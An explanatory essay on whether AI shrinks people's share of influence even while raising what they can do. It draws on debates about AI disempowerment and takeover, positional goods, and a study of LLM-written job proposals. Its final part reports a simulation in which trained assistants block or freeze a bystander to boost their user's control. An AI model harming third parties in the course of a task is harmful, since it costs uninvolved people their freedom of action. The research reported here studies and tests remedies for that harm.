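# Absolute and relative human power when AI raises what people can do but shrinks their share of influence

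## Two ways to measure a person's power

There are two common ways to measure a person's power. Absolute capability is what the person can bring about, regardless of what anyone else can do. Share of influence is the person's part of the total influence over an outcome, an economy or a society. In much of ordinary life the two rise and fall together, so people don't need to say which one they mean. But when everybody gains and some gain much faster, the others become more capable while their share of influence shrinks. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have this effect if it lets ordinary people do more than before but brings larger gains to AI systems or to the AI owners (the people and firms holding the capital that produces and runs those systems). Whether ordinary people would then have lost power depends on the measure, and on whether they lose anything through their smaller share that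 their greater capability does not make up for.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, drew this distinction in April 2024 in a comment on an online forum. Chris Leong (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, had shared a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could mean either of two different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high absolute standard of living, and others generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep humans in perpetual poverty and the future goes badly for them. Barnett thought the first world acceptable and more or less the default outcome, and the second much worse and less likely. He has also compared the human position with that of the aristocracy during industrialisation. He complained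 that a writer who doesn't separate the two worlds can argue for a broad range of outcomes and then let the reader assume that the whole range is bad.

Dung conceded that he could have explained his notion more clearly. He replied that it fitted the oppressed world, since he had mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He still regarded both outcomes as significant. Dung was not using the word for a rich humanity with a small share of influence, though other writers do.

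*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that needs no sudden takeover and no AI system that plots for power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have taken around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Most people can buy things because they can do useful work, and firms make what those people will buy. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce for them. Losses in one system then spread to the others, because wealth buys political influence, which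 in turn protects wealth. In the paper's account, humans end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

That last phrase concerns an absolute level. People who cannot command resources are worse off whatever anyone else has, and Kulveit and colleagues call this condition an existential catastrophe. They also make a claim about shares, which they distinguish by name. Under "relative disempowerment", humans stay wealthy through capital they own or government payments, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Under "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. One way the first can lead to the second is that AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even as total output grows. On that account, the falling share matters because it later reduces the resources people can command.

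Kulveit and colleagues count the relative condition as a loss even if it never turns into the absolute one. Quality of life might stay at or above today's level, they write, and humanity would still have lost an enormous potential, because it could no longer direct economic resources to ends it chose. Their baseline is what people might have done had they kept control of a much larger economy, rather than people's own past or the power of AI systems. Barnett could agree with all of this and still call the comfortable world acceptable. Much of the disagreement is about which baseline matters, and the rest is about whether the comfortable world would stay comfortable.

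They offer a historical parallel for culture. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now have better tools for making art, wider means of spreading cultural knowledge and stronger ties between tribes than before, yet their cultures are marginal within modern states. The parallel does show that capability can grow while share of influence shrinks. But these peoples also lost land and self-government outright, so it is hard to say how much of their loss comes from a smaller share and how much from dispossession.

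### Means and margins

In *Leviathan* (1651; 1909 edition), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". This definition doesn't refer to other people, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has power in this sense if he has strength, tools and some knowledge of boats.

Eleven years earlier, in a treatise he circulated in manuscript, Hobbes had taken the idea further. He began there too with means, which were the faculties of body and mind and what people acquire by them, such as riches, authority and friends. But he added that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's. Equal powers destroy each other when opposed, leaving only the margin between unequal ones, so Hobbes concluded that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another".

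This conclusion depends on the premise that the powers oppose each other. Two neighbours who each dig a well on their own land have the full use of both wells, and it would be odd to say that neither has any power because the wells are equally deep. If the same neighbours go to court over a single well, one lawyer's skill matters only to the extent that it exceeds the other's. Hobbes's two definitions therefore suit different situations, and a person can be in both at once with respect to different things.

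Hobbes also brings comparison back in *Leviathan*. He defines natural power as the "eminence" of a person's faculties, so ordinary strength, which everyone has, hardly counts. A man's worth is his price, or what others would give for the use of his power, and it is "not absolute". An able general is worth much more in war than in peace, although his abilities are the same in both. Hobbes argues that even modest people care about having more power than others, because nobody can be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more. He thinks riches give a man power if he is generous, because they win him friends and servants. Without generosity, they offer no defence and "expose men to Envy, as a Prey".

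Barnett judged the comfortable world by its level of welfare, but when he discussed conflict he looked at how much more power one side has than another. In the exchange under Leong's post, he pointed out that inventing a gun does not make a person very powerful if other people can have guns too, and that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. He meant this as reassurance that a very clever AI system has no overwhelming advantage in a world full of other clever systems. The same reasoning applies to humans. If people need more capability to defend themselves as everyone else's grows, those whose capability only doubles may be less secure than before when others' grows by more.

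Philosophers now use separate terms for two kinds of power that Hobbes treated as one. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake many different actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Computer scientists' technical measure of empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about the future state of its environment, is closer to power-to. Power-over need not be harmful. A basketball coach, for example, has it over a team that consents to the training. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, which always requires someone to be dominated. People can gain power-to together, as when a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and so can the patients.

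Bales uses this distinction to argue that AI systems gaining power-to doesn't imply that humans will lose power, because that inference holds only for power-over. He also describes a further kind of loss, which he calls disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. In these terms, people in Barnett's comfortable world would keep the capacity to build good lives but might lose most of their say in where society goes. Bales mostly sets aside how bad that would be.

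### Goods that depend on what others have

Economists and philosophers call things whose value rests on comparison "positional goods," a term the economist Fred Hirsch coined in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. The book contrasts them with material goods, which more people can have as the economy grows. Its chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. The book's definition, as quoted in Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, includes "work position and other social relationships" along with goods and services. Jens Jørund Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) interprets their common feature as a supply that is fixed or nearly so.

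How much of life fits that description is debatable. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2016) accepts that only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, and that barriers to entry limit places in a few professions, such as medicine, in a similar way. But neither the number of companies nor the number of posts within a company is fixed, and employers in many skilled trades keep looking for more people to hire. Lee thinks Hirsch overestimated how many goods are positional. If Lee is right, a smaller share of total capability would hurt people at the very top of the job market but not most others, at least while the number of posts can grow.

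In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, the Italian economist Ugo Pagano restated a stricter definition of "positional" goods that he had first given in 1999. He thought Hirsch had used the term for two different things. Some goods, such as a resort that nobody can reproduce, are scarce by nature. One person can enjoy the resort without making others worse off, except by crowding it, and equals could share its use equally. Power and prestige are scarce in a social sense, because one person can have them only if somebody else has the opposite. A person can't dominate, for example, unless somebody else is dominated, so Crusoe can have neither status nor this kind of power until Friday arrives. Pagano calls only these socially scarce goods positional.

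Pagano puts this into the standard economics of welfare with one coefficient. Suppose that one person acquires some amount of a good, and let *t* be the fraction of that amount that a second person thereby consumes. For a private good such as bread, *t* is 0. For a pure public good such as clean air, *t* is 1, because the second person breathes it too. For a pure positional good *t* is −1, because the second person consumes the same amount with a minus sign. Pagano then asks how much of each good a society should produce. For bread, the rule is that the buyer's willingness to give up other things for one more unit should equal what society must give up to make it:

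buyer's valuation = cost to society

For a good that is positional with respect to everybody else, the losses of all the others have to come off first:

buyer's valuation − sum of everyone else's valuations = cost to society

A buyer in an ordinary market ignores the subtracted sum, so society puts too much effort into positional goods, just as it puts too little into public ones. Pagano adds that much of this effort is wasted because rivals' efforts often offset each other, and all of them may end up where they would have been if nobody had tried.

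Pagano calls power and status zero-sum, but his arithmetic gives a sum of zero only for a pair, such as a master and a servant. If one of 100 people gains a unit of advantage over all the rest, the other 99 each lose a unit, and the total is −98. Bales avoids the label because one party's gain in power may not be the same thing as the other's loss, and adding them would require a common unit that nobody has supplied.

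Most philosophers use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's definition of a positional good, which is a good whose "absolute value" to the people who hold it depends on how their holding ranks against everyone else's. The definition appears in the abstract of their 2006 joint paper, which Brighouse posted in *More on Positional Goods* (2004). On this view, a fall in relative position can reduce what the good is worth to its holder, so even someone who doesn't care about comparisons has reason to mind it. Brighouse and Swift concluded that growth in the total amount of such a good cannot gradually improve the position of the worse off.

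Whether to take from those who have more is a further question. *Priority and Position* adopts their definition but denies that positional goods give a robust reason to level people down. Devon Cass sets out the opposing view that, because some goods are partly positional, even people who at first cared only about the badly off have reason to favor distributing those goods equally, or not too unequally.

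The three definitions lead to different tests for a loss of power. An unspoilt stretch of coast is positional for Hirsch, because there is only so much of it, but not for Pagano, because owning it requires nobody's subjection. Pagano's model case is a master's authority over a servant. Skill at writing letters of application is harder to classify. Hirsch would call the job positional rather than the skill, because nothing limits the supply of the skill. The skill isn't positional for Pagano either, because one person's having it doesn't require anyone else to consume a negative quantity of it. But it is positional for Brighouse and Swift, because it is worth less to an applicant once the other applicants have it. So to find out whether someone has lost power, Hirsch would ask whether the places of command are limited, Pagano would ask who is now under whom, and Brighouse and Swift would ask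 what the person's old abilities are still worth. The last question covers the most cases, and it fits AI best because it applies even to people who have kept every ability they had.

### A fixed prize and a growing total

Arithmetic makes the gap between capability and share easier to see. What follows is an invented illustration and does not come from data. Suppose that several parties compete for one thing whose total does not grow, such as one job, one seat or one piece of land, and that each party's chance is in proportion to its capability:

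chance of winning = own capability ÷ total capability

Each unit of capability works like a ticket in a lottery. At the start, 100 people hold one unit each. Then AI doubles everyone's capability, and AI owners add another 1,800 units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each person | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Capability of the 100 people together | 100 units | 200 units |
| Capability that AI owners add | none | 1,800 units |
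| Total | 100 units | 2,000 units |
| Each person's share | 1% | 0.1% |
| A task that needs 1.5 units | out of reach | possible |
| Chance of winning a fixed prize | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each person can now do a task that was impossible before, but their chance at the prize has fallen tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If AI had doubled everyone's capability and the owners had added nothing, each person would still have become able to do the task, and their chance would have stayed at 1 in 100.

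A person's share adds no new information when the prize being divided grows along with total capability. Suppose an economy's output equals the total in the table, and each person receives a part in proportion to their capability. Someone whose share falls from 1% of 100 to 0.1% of 2,000 now receives 2 instead of 1, twice as much from a tenth of the share. A smaller share hurts only if the prize stays the same size, and even then the loss disappears if the prize becomes ten times as valuable to whoever wins it.

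The answer also depends on the comparison group, the agents a person is compared with. Among the 100 people in the example, each still has a 1% share. That share falls only if AI owners are competing for the same thing; otherwise, the 1,800 units should not be counted in the total.

Giving all 100 people more capability cannot restore their old 1% shares while the owners keep their 1,800 units. If each person had 18 units instead of 2, each share would be 0.5%, and at 162 units it would be 0.9%. One person could regain 1% with about 20 units if everyone else's units stayed the same. Each person therefore has a reason to strive for more, but if they all do, most of their efforts cancel out, as Pagano expected of positional competition.

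Proportional chances are a mild assumption, because many contests favour the strongest more sharply than a lottery does. One way to represent this is to square each contestant's capability before calculating their share of the total. If 900 AI owners hold 2 units each, they add 900 contestants of ordinary size, and a person's chance is still 1 in 1,000. If a single owner holds all 1,800 units, the chance drops to about 1 in 810,000. The number of AI owners doesn't affect a person's chance under the proportional formula, but it may account for most of the change in a sharper contest.

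### Why a smaller share might matter

The clearest reason to care about a person's share of power is that people compete for things in fixed supply, such as a political office or land in a particular place. This reason does not apply to things people can make more of, so anyone who claims that a falling share has done harm in those cases needs a different argument.

One such argument is that a person may be rich and capable but stay that way only as long as a stronger party allows it. On a view that Bales takes from earlier political philosophy, someone who can illegitimately control others dominates them, even without using that ability. People in Barnett's comfortable world might then be dominated by a stronger party even though everyone treats them well.

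Barnett thinks the stronger side would usually choose to trade rather than fight. In his replies under Leong's post, he cited economic models in which war costs more and is riskier than trade, so that even parties with nothing in common prefer to bargain. He maintained that these models hold when one side is much more powerful than the other. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that economists understand war well enough for their models to be relied on. Dai noted that bargaining could fail if an AI faction put its chance of winning a war at 99% and the humans put theirs at 50%, because each side would demand more than the other was willing to grant. Bales points out that trade protects the weaker party while it has something to offer, and very capable AI systems might have little use for human labour. They would then have less reason to control people, but also less reason to avoid harming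 them. Both objections make the comfortable world depend on relative strength, which a measure of what each person can do today leaves out, though neither shows that this world would collapse.

The remaining reason is that people may value their standing relative to others for its own sake. Hobbes observed that kings who have made themselves secure go on to want fame or admiration, and Fred Hirsch listed social distinction among the things that economic growth cannot supply. Greater capability cannot make up for a loss of standing, because the person wanted to compare well with others. It is less clear that this is a loss of power, since someone who minds having become less important may still be able to do everything he could do before, and much more.

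## Job applicants who all gain the same writing tool

Even a job applicant who doesn't care about status has to compare well with the others, because the employer has only one post to fill. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write a tailored cover letter in seconds. If they helped all applicants equally, each applicant's chance of getting the job would stay the same, just as doubling everyone's tickets in a lottery leaves the odds unchanged.

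Real applicants differ, though, and employers read letters partly to judge who is able. LLMs may therefore raise the standard of writing, move some applicants ahead of others, and leave employers learning little from letters. Records from one online marketplace make it possible to study these effects separately.

### Before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers from all over the world reply with a bid and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the platform's internal records for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform added its own tool, which writes a proposal at the click of a button for workers on certain paid plans. Employers can't see who has used it.

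Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring the same way in both periods by having an LLM mark proposals 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions are about the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the post and understood its goal, and four are about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific marks count double, but they drop to zero if the proposal is almost a copy of another by the same worker. The score runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the LLM's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

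They then estimated how much the score, the bid, the worker's reputation on the platform and a few other things affected the chance of being hired. This puts a price on tailoring:

value of tailoring = effect of one standard deviation more tailoring ÷ effect of one dollar off the bid

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of scores) better helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement helped only as much as a $14.85 cut.

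| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Value of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| An application's chance of success (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |

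The first four figures in the "after" column cover March to July 2024, and the last two cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release.

The writing improved by this measure. Proposals from the platform's own tool scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the old norm. The scores were also more spread out than before, so employers probably didn't lose interest because the proposals had all come to look alike. The link between a good proposal and a good worker had changed. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to produce a more tailored one, and those with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if they got it. Among proposals from the platform's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower, and the score no longer predicted five-star work. Time spent still predicted it, but employers can't see how long a worker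 spent on a proposal.

In economics, a signal is an act that takes effort and reveals a hidden quality, an idea that follows a 1973 model by Michael Spence. It works only if the act takes less effort for people who have the quality. Two minutes of careful reading and writing was enough to serve as a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers had little other information about applicants. Galdin explained in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so a bit of information beyond the bid is very useful to them.

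Each application's chance of success fell by about half because employers received more than twice as many applications for each job. They posted roughly 1,400 of these jobs a month in both periods and filled nearly the same proportion of them, so the chance had to fall whatever the applications said. The number of workers applying rose by 46%, and the number of applications each of them sent rose by 23%. LLMs may have encouraged both increases, but the study doesn't establish that they did.

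### Who gains when the letter stops working

To find out who would win and lose from the end of signalling alone, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker in it has an ability and a cost of doing the job, meaning the lowest pay they would accept. They choose a bid and an amount of writing effort to maximise

expected gain = chance of being hired × (bid − cost of doing the job) − cost of writing effort

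Effort is easier for able workers, so they put in more of it and tend to send better proposals. Employers see the bid, the proposal and details such as the worker's reputation and country, and hire whoever seems to offer the best value. Galdin and Silbert can see from the data how bids and effort affect the chance of being hired, so they can work backwards from a worker's choices to the ability and cost that would make those choices best.

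Employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability an estimated $97 more than one at the 20th, a large gap given that the average winning bid was about $113. The correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55. Reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with writing free for everyone, which made proposals worthless as evidence. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The hiring rate fell most, by 24%, for able workers with high costs, because they had needed a good proposal to justify a higher bid. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers lost 4% of their surplus (what they earn beyond their costs), while employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for less able hires. Combined surplus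 fell by only 1%, so the effect was mostly to change who got the work.

The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. It also leaves out any effect of AI on how well people do the work itself. And because it estimates ability from the effort people choose to make, it may count an able programmer who hates writing as weak. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that effort does partly reflect ability, but it doesn't rule out such errors.

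Employers also came to value reputation about two-thirds more, which probably reduced the loss for able workers with a good record but would not help able newcomers. Before LLMs, a newcomer could show some promise with two minutes of work, which now shows much less. This is a loss even by the absolute measure, because these workers can write a better proposal than ever but can no longer use it to prove that they are good.

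*Labor market signals* (2026) found similar evidence outside this platform. In its two field experiments with cover letters, LLMs improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not get them more interview invitations, because the gains came in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by humans. This could restore some of the reward for effort, but only if recruiters can tell which letters humans wrote.

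### The arms race

The economist Robert Frank has long argued that people waste money competing for position. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) gives the example of a job interview. If some candidates buy expensive suits, the others make a worse impression unless they do the same. Once everybody has spent more, each candidate has the same chance of getting the job as before. Frank calls the harm that one buyer does to the others a positional externality.

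The same structure can apply to a writing tool. Suppose two equally good applicants want a job worth 100 to each of them. Using the tool costs 5 in fees and time. If only one applicant uses it, that person's chance of getting the job rises from 50% to 70%. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives applicant A's expected gain, then applicant B's.

| | B writes unaided | B uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
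| A writes unaided | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
| A uses the tool | 65, 30 | 45, 45 |

Each applicant gains 15 by using the tool, whatever the other does. So both use it, and each ends up with 45 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Positional goods and legal orderings* (Pagano and Vatiero, 2018) uses a similar table for workers who accept dangerous jobs to earn more than their neighbours. When everyone does so, they are all less safe and still earn no more than their neighbours.

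Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, stresses that people enter such races less out of envy than because many important rewards depend on relative spending. The waste is what people give up to compete, which for Frank is mainly leisure and other things whose value depends less on comparison.

But unlike a suit, an AI-written letter may take less time than what it replaces. If the tool is free and saves each applicant 3 in time, both end up with 53 and their chances are still even. Something like this happened on Freelancer.com, where the average time spent on an application fell by about a quarter. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the saving on writing offsets part of what workers lose.

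Cheaper writing can still lead to more expensive competition if able applicants keep trying to stand out. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, sets out a theory of how this could happen. To prove their ability, strong applicants must produce something so good that weaker ones wouldn't find it worth imitating. In a simplified version of the model, with a free tool and no other evidence of ability, this costs them

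cost of standing out = value of being recognised × (strong applicant's cost per unit of quality ÷ weak applicant's cost per unit)

Suppose that being recognized as strong is worth 100 points of effort to any applicant, and that each unit of quality takes a weak applicant 10 points and a strong one 5. The strong applicant has to produce 10 units, the most a weak applicant would produce to pass as strong, which takes 50 points in total. If AI cuts the effort per unit to 2 points for the weak applicant and 1.5 for the strong one, the weak applicant would be willing to produce up to 50 units. Matching that takes the strong applicant 75 points, even though each unit takes 70% less effort, and the employer learns only what it learned before. The strong applicant's total effort rises because it depends on the ratio between the two applicants' effort per unit, and AI reduces the weak applicant's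 effort by a larger proportion.

Freelancer.com doesn't look much like this, since applicants spent less time on each proposal and employers learned less from it. If applicants competed harder there, they did it by sending more applications. Vaccari's kind of competition seems more likely where applicants submit a portfolio or a long project and employers still study it closely.

Critics of Frank think markets often limit such waste on their own. Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real but argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste. Vlad Tarko argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, that markets tend to break up the worst contests into competing hierarchies. In hiring, that might mean some employers choose by work samples and others by references, so that no single document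 is worth much effort. Employers who now judge applicants by reputation rather than proposals have taken a step in this direction, though building a reputation takes far longer than writing a letter.

Frank favours taxes on high incomes to slow spending races. Pagano and Vatiero describe older legal remedies, including sumptuary laws, which restricted luxuries such as silk. A ban on AI-written letters would be a modern equivalent, but hard to enforce where employers can't tell whether an applicant used AI. A supervised work trial avoids the problem because the applicant has to do the task unaided. But trials take employers' time, and Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* notes that firms sometimes have to sort through 250 or more candidates.

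### When the total can grow

Even if the number of vacancies is fixed on a given day, employers and workers could both gain if AI helped the right people find the right jobs. Galdin and Silbert think this is possible where work is easier to find, because applicants could use LLMs to explain which kinds of job they want. In a crowded market, applicants have more reason to persuade than to inform, so they will use LLMs to look as good as possible for every job. Employers could still gain from using LLMs to describe their jobs more clearly, since they usually want applicants to understand the work.

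Weak writers are another group who might gain fairly. Vaccari cites a 2025 study by Wiles and colleagues in which a writing tool that did not use generative AI led to more hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. Employers had apparently been overlooking people who could do the job but wrote badly. The kind of help may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that better writing spoils a signal. Before LLMs, employers on Freelancer.com paid for tailoring to the job, while the Freelancer.com study found no clear value in general qualities such as good English. A tool that only corrected the English would probably have helped able people who write badly without affecting the useful signal. A tool that also makes applicants look as if they have studied the job hides which of them actually have.

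AI could also create more jobs by making the work itself cheaper or better. There is little sign of this in the number of small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com, but the sample excludes hourly and larger jobs and ends in mid-2024. Even if the number of jobs grew, people would still compete for each one, so a rejected applicant would benefit only if there was another job worth having.

### Stronger tools for some

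So far every applicant has had much the same tool. Suppose instead that both applicants in the table use the ordinary one, and A then pays another 5 for a better version that brings A's chance back to 70%. A's expected gain is 60 and B's is 25. B writes a better letter than before AI existed but has half the expected gain B had then. If B can't afford the better version, extra skill with the ordinary one may not be enough to make up the difference, however skilled B becomes.

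An advantage in writing alone may not last, because it depends on employers still trusting letters. By the spring of 2024, hiring rates on Freelancer.com were about the same for poorly and highly tailored proposals, before adjusting for other differences between applicants. Even an exceptional writing tool would have given an applicant little advantage there. An automated agent could still help by finding vacancies first or applying for hundreds of them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that after ChatGPT, employers considered about 17 of the average 63 applications per job, and they assume that early applications were more likely to be considered. If so, an agent that applies within seconds would help its user until everyone else had one.

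Access also depends on how many firms sell the tool. In Vaccari's model, two or more firms selling the same finished technology compete until they charge no membership fee and only the cost of computing for usage, and employers can still tell which applicants are able. A single seller can charge more, and may profit when weak applicants buy help and employers can't distinguish them from able ones who write unaided. A seller can also profit by improving the tool for weak applicants, because able ones then have to buy more of it to stand out. The seller isn't applying for the job, so its growing income doesn't lower anyone's chance of being hired, although its fees reduce what the job is worth to the person who gets it. But if the same firm offered an agent that could do the programming, applicants would be competing with the agent as well as with each other.

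## An assistant that helps one person and hinders another

An AI tool can also harm people who aren't competing with its user. A hospital robot that works for a nurse may clear the nurse's path by leaving a trolley in the way of a patient or another member of staff. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied this problem in small simulated worlds. Each world contains a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander the assistant isn't told to help. Yang and colleagues measured each person's power by how much that person's actions affect what happens next, so they could see whether the bystander lost power in absolute terms or only relative to the user.

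### Measuring power in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted one that researchers wouldn't have to redesign for every task. The measure treats the world as a channel through which an agent sends messages to its future. An agent has more empowerment the more an observer could learn about its actions from their results.

Suppose that a person in a corridor can go left or right and does each half the time. If going left always leads to the left-hand room and going right to the right-hand one, the person's later position reveals which action they took. That answers one yes-or-no question, so the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If both doors are locked, the person stays in the corridor whatever they do and has 0 bits. If the corridor is so crowded that they reach the room they chose only three times in four, the calculation is

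empowerment = 0.75 × log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

The 0.75 and 0.25 are the chances of ending up in the chosen room and the other one, and 0.5 is how often the person ends up in each room overall. The result is low because chance alone would put the person in the chosen room half the time. If they reached the chosen room nine times in ten, they would have 0.53 bits.

This quantity is called mutual information. The original measure is the highest mutual information possible across all the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it concerns what the agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, stresses that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world and need not act on it. Yang and colleagues instead use "effective empowerment", the mutual information under one particular way of choosing actions. Their assistant doesn't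 know how the user will behave, so they assume that the user acts at random. Their program tries each possible first move many times, lets everybody move randomly for a few steps and records where the user ends up. This idea of power is narrow because it covers only how much a person's next move affects where they will be shortly afterwards.

The measure appeals to researchers who build assistants because an assistant can raise a user's empowerment without working out what the user wants. An assistant that acts on a wrong guess about a person's goal may do harm, whereas an open door is useful for many goals.

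### What counts as disempowering a bystander

Yang and colleagues define the bystander's loss by comparison with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They add up the bystander's empowerment over time, giving later moments slightly less weight, and take the difference:

bystander's loss = empowerment with the reference assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

If the result is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. The formula doesn't include the user's empowerment, so a gain for the user doesn't by itself count as a loss for the bystander. Some invented figures show how much this measure can differ from a measure of shares.

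| | User | Bystander | Bystander's share | Bystander's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference assistant | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 67% | |
| User freed, bystander unaffected | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 40% | none |
| User freed, bystander blocked | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 25% | 0.5 bits |
| Both hindered | 0.25 bits | 0.5 bits | 67% | 0.5 bits |

In the second row, the bystander's share falls steeply, but they can still do everything they could before. In the last row, they lose half their empowerment while their share stays the same. However, the definition depends on the choice of reference, so even a fairly harmless assistant would count as disempowering when compared with a very considerate one.

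Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such losses add up. It concerns what they call trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment by at least a certain amount and lower the bystander's by at least a certain amount. If the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant would, it disempowers the bystander whenever

extra trade-off actions × smallest loss from each > largest possible gain from everything else

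For example, ten extra actions that each cost the bystander at least 0.2 bits cost at least 2 bits in total. If everything else the assistant does differently gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. (The theorem also gives later actions less weight, which this example ignores.)

The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption, because it assumes that the assistant takes harmful actions more often and then adds up the harm. Its most useful special case is a bottleneck. When an assistant closes a passage, the bystander can reach only some of the places they could reach before. If closing the passage also gives the user more control, an assistant that keeps closing passages will disempower the bystander unless its other actions make up for the loss. Only an experiment can show whether assistants learn to behave this way.

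### Boxes in the hallway

The simulated worlds are grids of 5 × 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, in some versions after fetching a key. They can't move boxes or walk through each other. Each earns a reward for reaching their goal. When they share a goal, both can stand on it at once, so neither has to fail for the other to succeed. The assistant learns by trial and error over 250 rounds of training, and its reward is the user's empowerment. It has no information about either person's goal.

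In the first of four hand-designed grids, the user starts boxed into a corner and the bystander starts with more empowerment. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which gives the user more freedom but shuts the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. It could also pull the box back later, but it never does because nothing in its training rewards it for letting the bystander out.

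Yang and colleagues then tested an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them. It helped the user less and did about as much harm to the bystander. This counts against the idea that limiting an assistant's abilities makes it safe for other people, at least in this grid. An assistant with no body, which could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander.

In the last grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander. It probably did this because a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the user's way, which makes the results of the user's moves more predictable.

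The results also hold when power isn't measured in bits. Yang and colleagues trained other assistants to maximise the number of squares the user could reach and two measures of how varied the user's later positions were. The bystander lost power under every objective in all four grids. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations of the first grid that moved the key and goal. The four exceptions had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box to the right. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, so a conflict between their goals didn't cause it.

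Hand-designed grids may still exaggerate the problem, since a designer can choose grids where it occurs. In a revised version of the study, Yang and colleagues therefore generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. They trained assistants on two objectives: raising the user's empowerment and getting the user to a goal the assistant knew. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Extra abilities give an assistant more ways to obstruct people, but they may also let it help the user without hindering others.

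These percentages can't show how often a real assistant would cause such harm. The program that generated the layouts deliberately started the user in a cramped position with boxes alongside, and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. This gave the user much to gain and the bystander much to lose. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment needs a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every layout. The simulated bystander also finds a route by a fixed method and has no assistant of their own, whereas a person in a hospital corridor could ask the robot to move the trolley, or push the trolley away themselves.

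### Counting both people

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues did not expect this to solve the problem fully, but it worked better than they predicted. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than with the original assistant.

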